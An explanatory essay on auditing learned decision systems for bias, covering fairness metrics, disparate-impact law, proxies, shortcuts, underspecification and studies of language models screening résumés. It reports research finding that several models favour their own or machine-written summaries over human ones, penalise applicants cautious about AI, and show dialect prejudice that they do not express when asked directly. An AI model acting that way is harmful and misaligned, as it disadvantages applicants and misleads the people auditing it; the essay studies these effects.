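# Unanticipated bias in learned systems: can auditing for one bias rule out others?

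## What does a bias audit measure?

A bias audit tests whether a decision-making system treats groups of people differently. For example, it might check whether the system picks men for interviews more often than women, or approves fewer loans for one religious group than for another. Auditors test many kinds of software this way. The hard cases are learned systems, which get their decision rules from data, unlike older programs, which follow rules written by a person.

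*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes how one learned hiring system worked in 2021. A startup, pymetrics, had a client's best employees, usually 50 to 100 of them, play twelve short computer games. A fitting procedure then looked for differences between their play and that of a comparison sample, and the resulting model scored job applicants on how closely they resembled the high performers. The procedure used the data to set how much each measured habit counted, so nobody could know how the model would treat women or Black applicants until someone checked. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, are also learned systems, and an employer can set one to reading résumés with a paragraph of instructions.

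Auditors usually check for differences across a protected attribute, a personal characteristic on which law or ethics forbids unequal treatment. *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (Chen, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) lists the common ones as sex, race, age, religion, disability status and national origin.

### Bias as a measurement, bias as a wrong

A bias audit measures systematic differences in a system's decisions that are linked to an attribute. In ordinary speech "bias" is an accusation, but here it refers only to such a difference. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven language models on hiring, lending and university admissions, explicitly adopts this definition and leaves the question of unfairness to a later look at the context.

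One of their results shows why the two senses need to be kept separate. The model QwQ-32B chose candidates for interview 4 percentage points more often when the résumé showed stronger Spanish. At a bilingual call centre, that may be what the employer wants. For a job in which nobody speaks Spanish, it starts to look like a preference for one ethnic group. The gap is the same in both cases, and further measurement of the model can't settle which it is, because that depends on the job. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) frames the legal version of that judgement as a question about any screening device: "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces US job-discrimination law.

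### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law recognises two kinds of discrimination in hiring, and most audit practice developed around them. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a practice that is neutral on its face but harms one group more than others, whatever the employer intended.

The idea of disparate impact goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion critical of the doctrine, recounts the history. Duke Power required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with performing the job, and both disadvantaged Black applicants and employees more. The lower courts had found no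 intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on job discrimination, also covered "practices that are fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

A disparate-impact case now has three steps. The complainant must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defence succeeds, the complainant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. A statistical gap is therefore only the start of such a case, and the employer may be able to justify the practice that causes it.

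Wilson and colleagues note that software developers often reduce the ban on disparate treatment to a ban on using protected attributes, such as sex or race, as model inputs. To check for disparate impact, developers have to examine the model's outputs.

### Several numbers from one set of applicants

Suppose an employer has 200 applicants, 100 men and 100 women. A learned system scores each applicant by estimating the probability that they would do the job well. For simplicity, it gives only two scores, 0.9 and 0.1, and everyone who scores 0.9 gets an interview. Suppose also that we know which applicants are capable, though in practice nobody would.

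| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Scored 0.9, interviewed | 50 | 30 |
| Capable people among those interviewed | 45 | 27 |
| Scored 0.1, rejected | 50 | 70 |
| Capable people among those rejected | 5 | 7 |
| Capable people in total | 50 | 34 |

A is 1 for men and 0 for women. Ŷ is 1 if an applicant gets an interview, Y is 1 if the applicant is capable, and S is the applicant's score. P(X | Z) is the share of people with property Z who also have property X.

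The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a)

For men it is 50/100 = 0.50 and for women 30/100 = 0.30. Dividing a group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often gives the impact ratio:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) / P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60

The four-fifths rule sets a threshold of 0.8 for this ratio. It appears in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978 (EEOC, 2024). Enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but not a ratio above 0.8. The invented employer's ratio of 0.60 is below the threshold.

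The rule applies only "generally" because the guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. If the example had only ten men and ten women, with five men and three women interviewed, the ratio would still be 0.60, but handing out the eight interviews at random would produce a gap at least that large about 65 percent of the time. In the full example, with 200 applicants, a random draw would do so less than 1 percent of the time. The guidelines therefore allow a ratio below 0.8 when the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. They also allow one when special recruiting has made the pool of minority or female candidates atypical. A ratio above 0.8 can still count against an employer if the gap is significant in statistical and practical terms, or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying. The guidelines do not cover age or disability, which fall under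 other statutes.

The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) set out how the same requirements might apply to selection tools that use AI. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion calling the guidelines themselves unconstitutional, arguing that they contemplate liability for unequal effects without regard to likely intent and so push employers towards decisions based on race. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 rescinding its interpretive guidelines, with effect from January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. None of this repeals the disparate-impact provision in Title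 VII, which private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce. New York City's audit law for hiring tools also relies on the ratio.

A ratio can make a small gap look large. If an employer interviews 5 percent of men and 3 percent of women, the impact ratio is again 0.60, though only two women in a hundred lose out. The statistical parity difference subtracts instead of dividing:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20

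Zero means equal selection rates, and the minus sign means that women do worse. (Chen and colleagues drop the sign and report only the size.)

Neither of these measures takes any account of who can do the job. The equal opportunity difference does, by comparing true-positive rates, the share of capable people in each group whom the system selects:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1) = 27/34 − 45/50 = 0.79 − 0.90 = −0.11

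A capable woman has a 79 percent chance of an interview, and a capable man has a 90 percent chance. This gap is about half the gap in selection rates, because fewer of the women in this pool are capable. A related measure, the average odds difference, also includes the false-positive rates, which are the shares of incapable people who get an interview (3 of 66 women, 5 of 50 men). The difference in those rates is −0.05, and averaging it with the −0.11 difference for capable people gives −0.08.

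Both measures depend on Y, whether an applicant is capable, which an employer learns only by hiring them. In practice, the employer can't identify the seven capable women and five capable men it rejected. Auditors have to use a proxy for capability, such as a past manager's rating, and the proxy may itself be biased.

Calibration concerns the scores themselves. A system is calibrated for a group if, among the members who receive a given score, the predicted share turns out to have the outcome:

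P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s, for every score s and every group a

Among people who score 0.9, 45 of 50 men and 27 of 30 women are capable, a rate of 0.9 for both groups. Among those who score 0.1, 5 of 50 men and 7 of 70 women are capable, a rate of 0.1 for both. The invented system is therefore perfectly calibrated for men and for women. But its decisions on the same people fail the four-fifths rule by a wide margin and pass over capable women at about twice the rate of capable men (7 of 34 against 5 of 50). Some fairness metrics are mathematically incompatible, so the statement that a system "passed a bias audit" means very little unless it names the metric.

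### Comparing outcomes, comparing pairs

Everything so far describes one kind of audit, the outcome audit. The auditor takes real applicants, or a sample meant to resemble them, sorts them by group and compares the groups' outcomes.

The pymetrics procedure is a fairly careful example. Before releasing a model, the company ran it on past players who had volunteered their sex and race, typically more than 10,000 of them, and compared the groups' pass rates. Because the result can depend on the cut-off, the company checked final models at the 50th and 70th percentiles of scores and required the lowest group's pass rate to exceed four-fifths of the highest at both. Wilson and colleagues, who had access to the source code, confirmed that the company did this.

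An outcome audit is useful because it detects a gap in selection rates whatever the cause. The model may react to a name, a career break or a pattern that no human would notice. The selection rates reflect the combined effect, so they do not identify the cause. A ratio of 0.60 might come from a model that marks women down or from a pool in which the women happened to have less relevant experience. The result also applies only to the pool tested, which is why pymetrics repeated its tests on real applicants after a model went into use. An auditor also needs to know who belongs to which group. The pymetrics survey covered gender and ethnicity or race, so an auditor could not have used it to calculate an impact ratio for age or disability.

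In a paired test, the auditor submits two inputs that differ only in a signal of one attribute and compares the decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues ran such a test on loan applications, changing only one sentence, about the applicant's religious affiliation. Across 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair, the model's written reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other, without giving religion as a reason in either.

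The invented employer could run such a test too, by making two copies of each of the 200 applications, one under a man's name and one under a woman's. Suppose both copies get the same decision in 170 pairs, only the man's copy gets an interview in 22, and only the woman's does in 8. The net effect of the name is then (22 − 8)/200, or 7 percentage points in favour of men. Arcuschin and colleagues use McNemar's test to judge whether such a difference could be luck. The test uses only the pairs where the two decisions differed. If the name made no difference, those 30 pairs should split about evenly, and a split at least as lopsided as 22 to 8 would occur less than 2 percent of the time.

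Because only the name changed, the paired test shows that the name caused the difference, which an outcome audit cannot do. But the name explains only about 7 points of the 20-point gap in selection rates, assuming it has the same effect on men's and women's applications. The other 13 points come from elsewhere in the applications, and may reflect real qualifications or features that correlate with sex but have no bearing on the work. The paired test cannot distinguish between these because it held all of those features fixed.

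A system can therefore pass either test and fail the other. A model that ignores names but marks down career breaks would pass a paired test on names and could still reject women in large numbers. A model that lowers the score of every applicant with a woman's name would fail the paired test. It would still select men and women at equal rates, giving a ratio of 1.0 in an outcome audit, if the women in the pool were better qualified by just enough to offset the deduction.

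A more awkward problem with pairs is that auditors can't change a person's sex or race on paper, only a signal of it, and signals differ. Arcuschin and colleagues signalled gender by swapping pronouns, altering a first name ("Neil" to "Neila") or adding an explicit marker such as "male Director". On the hiring task, Claude Sonnet 4 favoured women in all four versions with a reported effect, by 2.8 to 5.1 points. A name may also suggest class or age, so changing it can change several signals at once. Some edits also produce people who hardly exist. The lending example above paired the name Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation, even though the researchers had used a second language model to screen out faulty variations. How a model treats an improbable applicant may be a poor guide to how it treats ordinary ones.

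### The question

Passing a bias audit shows something narrow, whichever design the auditor chooses. In an outcome audit, a pass means that one metric, computed for one attribute on one pool, stayed within a set limit. In a paired test, it means that one signal of the attribute made no detectable difference.

Suppose a system has passed this kind of test on attribute A, such as sex. What can we conclude about its decisions on an untested attribute B, such as age; on combinations of A and B, such as older women; and on attributes nobody thought to name?

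## Why do learned systems acquire biases nobody tested for?

An audit that finds no sex bias is at least weak evidence against age bias if the two tend to share a cause, but it is hardly any evidence if they have separate causes. Learned systems acquire biases from both shared and separate causes, often without anyone having made a decision about any group.

### Past decisions as labels

A typical hiring or lending model learns from examples that pair inputs, such as the words of a résumé, with a label, the answer the model should predict. Employers rarely know who would have done the job well, but they know whom they hired, so they may use that as the label.

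Suppose recruiters used to hire 40 percent of qualified men and 20 percent of equally qualified women. A model that predicts those decisions will be more accurate if it gives women lower scores. It can do this without data on anyone's sex, by relying on words that women use more often. Testing the model on more of the same records won't expose the problem, because the same recruiters made those decisions and the low scores for women count as correct predictions.

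The best-known case is a recruiting tool that Amazon began building in 2014. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, describes the tool based on accounts from five people familiar with the project. It rated applicants from one to five stars, using 500 models for particular jobs and locations, each trained to recognise some 50,000 terms from past résumés. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés containing "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges. They gave little weight to common programming skills but favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which appeared more often on male engineers' résumés.

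Amazon edited the models to make them neutral to the offending terms. According to Dastin's sources, this did not guarantee that the models wouldn't sort people in other discriminatory ways. The company disbanded the team by the start of 2017, partly because of bias and partly because the models recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

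Dastin reports that the training résumés covered ten years and came mostly from men, but not what the models had to predict. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes the training material as previous human decisions. The difference matters because a shortage of women in the data does not by itself make the word "women's" count against an applicant. If recruiters had accepted men and women at the same rate, the word would have predicted nothing. It would count against an applicant if recruiters turned women down more often, or if the model rewarded résumés for resembling those of a mostly male workforce.

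Labels drawn from biased human decisions are likely to produce several biases at once. Recruiters who undervalue women may also undervalue older or disabled applicants, and a model fitted to their decisions will tend to reproduce all of these biases. Deleting the word "women's" from the model's inputs would not correct the others.

### A convenient target

A learned system can acquire a bias even from accurate, unprejudiced data if the data record the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that American health systems used to find patients with complex needs. Patients with high scores could get extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. The program was supposed to identify the people who needed this help most, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost in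 the coming year. It based this prediction on the previous year's insurance claims and did not use race as an input.

The researchers had the program's inputs, scores and target, which outsiders rarely get. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients at or above the 97th percentile of scores qualified automatically for the extra help. The hospital asked doctors to consider it for patients above the 55th percentile.

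| At the same risk score | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost, median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost, top 5 percent of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic illnesses, 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

As a prediction of cost, the program was well calibrated for both groups. An auditor who compared predicted with actual spending would have passed it. But Black patients with the same score were considerably sicker. Write R for the score, C for cost, H for the number of chronic illnesses, and E for an average. The program came close to satisfying

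E(C | R, Black) = E(C | R, White)

while in the population

E(C | H, Black) < E(C | H, White)

Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of illnesses. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to reach the same predicted cost. Predicting cost more accurately would not have helped.

Obermeyer and colleagues measured the effect of this bias by simulating swaps at the 97th percentile of risk scores, the cutoff for automatic qualification. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The swaps raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Doctors' discretion had corrected very little of this disparity. The patients who enrolled were 19.2 percent Black, and the share would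 have been 18.3 percent if the hospital had enrolled people at random within each band of scores.

The researchers then trained new models on the same data, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the top 3 percent ranked by predicted total cost, but 26.7 percent of the top 3 percent ranked by predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions. The second model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, which matters only if that is the goal. Its top 3 percent accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs, compared with 16.5 percent for the first model.

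Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including poverty, distance from care, transport, the demands of work and children, distrust of medicine and discrimination by doctors. Some of these also apply to poor or rural White patients, so the cost target probably underestimated their need for care too. In general, a bad target harms every group for which it differs from the real goal in the same way. There can easily be several such groups, including some that no discrimination law mentions.

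### Shortcuts

A model may also use the wrong evidence even when its labels and target are right. Geirhos and colleagues call a decision rule a shortcut if it does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the researchers moved the shapes, it did no better than guessing because it had been using location.

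Nothing in the training data ruled that out, because shape, location and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all gave the right answers. Similarly, a model for detecting pneumonia in X-rays performed surprisingly badly at hospitals outside its training data. It could identify which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token visible in the image. This information and each hospital's rate of pneumonia were enough for a reasonably good prediction.

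*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of this research, gives several reasons why models learn shortcuts even when better evidence is available. Training provides the right answers but doesn't show how to reach them. Simple patterns are often easier to learn than complicated ones. The relevant features may also be noisier than the shortcut, so the shortcut predicts better on the data at hand. This last reason seems especially relevant to hiring, since a résumé shows exactly which college someone attended but is a noisy guide to competence.

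The survey also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that data collection creates. Waterbirds appear mostly against water, so a designer could foresee a model relying on the background. If the only photographer who signs pictures happens to photograph waterbirds, a model may rely on the signature instead. To anticipate that, the designer would need to know how the dataset was assembled.

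Generic remedies don't solve this. Developers often use regularisation, a training penalty that discourages a model from relying on too many features or weighting them too heavily. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, consider a genuine cause and a shortcut that are perfectly correlated in the training data. The lasso, a common penalty, tends to keep one of the two and discard the other, and nothing ensures that it keeps the cause. If it keeps the shortcut, the model relies on the shortcut more than it would without the penalty. The ridge penalty, also common, shrinks the weight on the shortcut but can shrink the weight on the genuine cause as well.

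A shortcut like the hospital token produces a fairly isolated bias. It affects patients according to where they had their scan, and there is no general reason for it to accompany a bias by sex or age unless those groups use different hospitals. But Geirhos and colleagues also mention a shortcut in which a model fits the majority and has high error rates for everyone else. If a group makes up 2 percent of the data, raising its error rate from 10 to 30 percent adds only 0.4 percentage points to the overall rate. A model can therefore perform poorly on many groups of that size at once with little effect on its average accuracy.

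### Equal test scores, different models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argue in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that when several rules fit the data equally well, which one the developer gets is often an accident. They call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models with equally good test scores.

The usual way of checking a model cannot tell such models apart. Imagine an employer whose past applicants fall into two types: people with a current certificate and no career break, and people with a career break and a lapsed certificate. The first type did well in the job and the second did badly, because the certificate reflects skills the job needs. The check then runs as follows:

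1. The developer splits the records at random, trains on one part and holds back the other.
2. Training searches for a rule that makes few errors on the first part. "Accept people with a current certificate" and "accept people without a career break" are equally good.
3. The developer tests the chosen rule on the records held back. Because the split was random, certificates and career breaks go together there too. The two rules make the same decision about every person, so they get the same score.
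4. The employer starts using the model. A parent applies who took two years off and then renewed the certificate. One rule accepts this applicant and the other rejects them.

Holding out more of the same records for testing would not help, because they include nobody like the parent in step 4. In real data the overlap is seldom perfect, but the exceptions can be so rare that the difference is impossible to distinguish from noise.

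D'Amour and colleagues demonstrated this with models that predict eye pressure from a person's genes. Many genetic variants occur together so consistently that a model can use one in place of another. The researchers used UK Biobank data to build 1,000 models that differed in which variant represented each cluster of such variants. All of them performed about equally well on British participants, but performance varied far more on participants the study classed as "non-British". The rank correlation between the models' performance on the two groups was only 0.135, so picking the best model for British participants was barely better than picking at random for the non-British group.

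Such differences can arise even when the inputs are the same. In another experiment, the researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier on the same data, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random parts of training. The copies had almost identical accuracy, around 75.9 percent, but this didn't determine how well each would classify images unlike those in the training set.

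Bad rules can also arise without underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a model for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have drawn on information missing from the image. The most accurate model for that dataset would have to use the marks, so retraining on the same data would reproduce the fault. With underspecification, some equally accurate models may lack the fault. The developer could switch to one of those without losing accuracy, but only after testing for that specific fault.

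Biases that arise by chance during training are the hardest to infer from one another. One chance event may determine how a model treats career breaks, and another how it treats foreign qualifications. A single accidental rule can still disadvantage several groups. For example, a rule against career breaks would affect mothers, carers and people who have been ill. Because the outcome can change with the random seed, an audit's findings for one version of a model may not apply to the next, even if the developer retrains it on the same data.

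### Language models as screeners

An employer that asks a language model to read résumés usually supplies no labels. The model's tendencies come from its developer, who first trains it to predict the next word in a large body of text and then adjusts it using example answers and ratings. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (Mao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research that traces biases to both stages. Internet text contains stereotypes about many social groups, so the first stage can produce biases on many attributes at once, just as training on past hiring decisions can. Training for helpfulness can make models too agreeable, which Mao and colleagues suggest may lead them to favour affirming statements over sceptical ones.

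Their own experiment looked for a bias of that second kind. They took 566 real résumés and had a language model rewrite the opening paragraph of each to express different attitudes to AI. A cautious version emphasised checking AI's output and keeping humans in charge, while a pragmatic version described using AI without expressing trust or distrust. Seven models then compared versions of the same résumé. Claude 4.5 Sonnet preferred the pragmatic version to the cautious one by 72 percentage points (wins minus losses), GPT-4o by 79 and the older Claude 3 Haiku by 16. All seven also preferred a version that never mentioned AI to the cautious one, by between 6 and 62 points. The experiment doesn't establish that helpfulness training caused these preferences. The gaps were also measured between versions of the same person's résumé, and they mattered less when applicants had different qualifications.

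The most studied bias of this sort concerns who or what wrote the application. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, started with 2,245 résumés that people had posted on a résumé-building site before language models were widely used. Nine models each read the résumés without their opening summaries and wrote new summaries of ordinary length. Each model then acted as the recruiter and chose the stronger of two summaries of the same person, its own and the human one, shown in random order.

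Eight of the nine models chose their own summaries more often, with gaps in selection rates of 26 to 98 percentage points. The smallest model showed no such preference. To test whether the models simply wrote better summaries, Xu and colleagues controlled statistically for length, vocabulary, tone, grammar and how closely the summary matched the rest of the résumé. The larger models still had gaps of 67 to 82 points. Because each model had to pick one of two summaries, GPT-4o's gap of 82 points corresponds to choosing its own about 91 times in 100.

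Those controls capture only measurable features of the text, so the researchers also recruited 18 people to judge samples of the pairs. The three models they checked this way consistently chose their own summaries even when the human judges preferred the human-written one. The check was small, with three judges per comparison and 30 pairs each, but it counts against the idea that the models were just recognising better writing.

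It is less clear whether models prefer *their own* writing or machine writing in general. When Xu and colleagues compared models with each other, GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own by 39 points. They found no statistically significant self-preference between models when they used the human judgements as the standard of quality. Much of the gap against human writers could therefore be a preference for the style language models share.

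They also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Five people each entered a pool twice, once with their own summary and once with one written by the recruiting model, and the model picked four of the ten résumés. Résumés with the model's summary were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest advantages in fields such as sales and accounting. Candidates in a real pool would have different qualifications, so style should matter less.

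Telling GPT-4o to ignore whether a human or an AI had written the text cut its gap from 82 to 61 points, and the same instruction cut LLaMA-3.3-70B's from 79 to 30. Letting two very small models outvote the main one reduced the gaps to between 23 and 30 points, but a panel with two weak models may also be worse at spotting good candidates.

More recent work suggests that the effect shrinks when a model has more information. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write cover letters for 50 candidates in each of ten jobs, and nine of those models score them. The recruiting models broadly agreed on which writers they gave higher scores to. The largest average advantage for any writer fell from 0.45 to 0.12 once the recruiting models also saw the candidate's CV, but the choice of writer still affected rankings.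 In the worst pairing, where the stronger candidates used a small free model and the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2, it displaced about 1.8 of the 25 strong candidates. Adding letters from a single writer to every application already displaced about two.

Pagan and colleagues traced the preferences to features such as readability and similarity to the job advertisement. These features explained almost as much of the remaining variation in scores as the writer's identity did, which makes it less likely that the models were recognising their own work by some other means. Language models wrote all the letters in this study, so it doesn't show whether the newer models still mark down people who write their own letters.

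Smaller models can be sensitive to presentation more generally. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) padded invented résumés, polished them in the style of an AI or scrambled their layout, without changing the qualifications. Across six small open models, these edits changed the outcome of between 28.5 and 45.6 percent of comparisons between two candidates. Some of the new outcomes corrected earlier mistakes, and many pairs were equally qualified, so the figures measure instability rather than a bias in one direction.

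The audits that employers usually run would miss a preference for machine-written text. A paired test on names uses the same prose in both copies, so a model could pass it and still mark down everyone who writes their own application. Pagan and colleagues point out that the applicants who lose out aren't a legally protected group, although those without paid tools tend to be poorer. An audit of outcomes by sex would detect the preference only if men and women differed in how often they used AI to write or in which tools they used.

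## Can a system discriminate by race or sex without being told either?

A proxy is a feature that carries information about a protected attribute. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) gives the example of postal codes, which can stand in for ethnicity in cities with segregated neighbourhoods. Similarly, machine-written prose is a proxy for sex if men and women differ in how often they write with AI.

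Suppose that 80 percent of group 1 and 20 percent of group 2 live in a district called N. A hiring model knows where applicants live but not which group they belong to. It selects 50 percent of applicants from N and 20 percent of applicants from elsewhere, whatever their group. The selection rates are:

Group 1: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44

Group 2: 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.26

The impact ratio is 0.26/0.44 = 0.59, far below four-fifths. A paired test on names would miss this disparity.

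The gap of 18 percentage points is the product of two differences:

(0.8 − 0.2) × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.18

The first bracket measures how much more common the district is in one group than in the other, and the second measures how much the model favours the district. If either is zero, the feature produces no gap. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* draws much the same distinction between proxy capacity and proxy use.

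### Deleting the attribute

An employer might try to prevent discrimination by deleting group membership from the training data. Suppose its recruiters accepted 60 percent of applicants from group 1 and 30 percent from group 2, and ignored where applicants lived. Suppose also that the groups are the same size, and that 80 percent of group 1 and 20 percent of group 2 live in district N. The acceptance rate will then be 54 percent in N (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3) and 36 percent elsewhere (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3). A model trained to predict those decisions from district alone will learn to favour applicants from N, although the recruiters never considered district.

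If the model selects people at those two rates, it accepts about 50 percent of group 1 and 40 percent of group 2. Deleting the attribute has cut the gap from 30 points to about 11, but the better the remaining features identify the group, the more of the original gap remains. The deletion also lowers the chance of selection for members of group 1 who live outside N, from 60 percent to 36.

Computer scientists call withholding attributes such as race and sex from a system "fairness through unawareness", and they widely consider it naive, according to Xiang (2021) in *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias*. In 2019, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed protecting housing algorithms from disparate-impact claims if they were predictive and used neither protected attributes nor close proxies for them. The final rule, in 2020, dropped this protection.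 Xiang also notes that some developers avoid recording group membership for fear of discrimination claims, so they can't check whether unawareness prevented bias.

### Many weak clues

The employer could delete the district as well, but other features may carry the same information. Suppose a model sees several features x₁, x₂ and so on, which are independent of one another within each group. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an applicant belongs to group 1 are

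P(group 1 | x) / P(group 2 | x) = [P(group 1) / P(group 2)] × [P(x₁ | group 1) / P(x₁ | group 2)] × [P(x₂ | group 1) / P(x₂ | group 2)] × …

A feature that 60 percent of group 1 and 40 percent of group 2 have is a poor clue on its own. It multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and someone guessing from it would be right 60 percent of the time. But ten such features that all point to group 1 turn even odds into about 58 to 1. In practice some will point the other way, so a guesser would go with the majority. That guess is right about 85 percent of the time with 25 features and about 98 percent with 101. Real features overlap, so accuracy grows more slowly, but a résumé contains many of them.

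In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) observed this in résumés that had no names. They added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of four ethnic groups and two sexes to 100 invented résumés for jobs in Singapore. They asked a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to guess each candidate's sex, and scored the guesses with F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

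| What the résumé revealed | F1 for guessing sex |
|---|---|
| None of the added details | 0.47 |
| Languages | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.86 |
| All four | 0.98 |

Ethnicity was easier to infer, because languages alone were enough. Ordinary résumés probably reveal less, since the researchers chose these details for their stereotypical associations and human volunteers guessed almost as well.

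*Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested whether removing the languages field from résumés would be enough to stop models from inferring ethnic background. All 620 résumés listed the same language, English, and varied only in the prose about community work and interests. Nine open-weight models still guessed ethnic background correctly at an average rate of 0.757. Every model was always right when the cues were explicit, but with the faintest cues the models' rates ranged from 0.086 to 0.690. A field that looks harmless when tested with one model may therefore reveal ethnic background to another.

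### When is a proxy legitimate?

Some proxies also contain information relevant to the job. Suppose people from district N stay longer in their posts because they live nearby. The employer can argue that its model treats any two people with the same commute alike, and that a ban on using the district would force it to hire people it expects to leave. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) allows for this by defining proxy discrimination as the use of a proxy in a way that is inappropriate. An algorithm can search for proxy use, but judging whether the use is inappropriate requires what the paper calls a "normative judgment oracle", an outside authority that decides which uses are acceptable.

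Critics reply that this defence excuses almost everything. A fitting procedure keeps a feature because it helps predict what the employer asked for, so nearly every proxy in a learned model will look useful. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) describes the complaint that the business-necessity defence has weakened so much that it covers almost anything that furthers a firm's goals.

Comparing people within the same group can settle part of this dispute. If residents of N stay longer than other people even within group 2, the district carries information about the job beyond group membership. If they don't stay longer within either group, the district predicts only by standing in for group membership, and the employer's argument fails. But a proxy that passes this check can still be objectionable. N may produce better workers because it has better schools, which it may have because group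 1 was long the richer group.

The two sides then disagree about what discrimination law is for. Xiang describes one principle, anti-classification, under which it is wrong to treat people differently on the basis of a protected attribute, so using the district is acceptable if it really predicts performance. Under the rival principle, anti-subordination, the law should dismantle hierarchies between groups, even if that means taking group membership into account, so a rule that passes on the effects of unequal schools needs a stronger justification than accuracy.

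Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, argues that US law has no clear test for proxies and proposes that, among equally accurate models, only the one with the weakest total proxy power should be acceptable. If two models predict loan repayment equally well and only one uses the postcode, the lender should choose the other. This is a sensible tie-breaker, and ties may be common, given how many equally accurate models D'Amour and colleagues obtained from the same data. It doesn't help when dropping the postcode makes the predictions worse, because someone still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap between groups.

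### Models that pass when asked directly

A language model can also infer race or sex from indirect signals. Developers have usually trained the model not to express prejudice, but that training seems to work much better on some signals than on others.

The best-known early demonstration used dialect. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 models tweets in African American English or standardised American English and asked about the people who wrote them. In one set of 2,019 pairs, the two tweets had the same meaning and differed only in dialect. None of these prompts mentioned race. GPT-4's top adjectives for writers of African American English included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant", although when the researchers asked it directly about African Americans, its top adjectives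 included "intelligent" and "brilliant".

The models also matched writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet, they convicted 68.7 percent of defendants who used African American English and 62.1 percent of the others. In imaginary first-degree murder cases, they chose the death penalty for 27.7 percent of the first group and 22.8 percent of the second. Real trials don't work this way, so the size of these gaps is weak evidence about real decisions.

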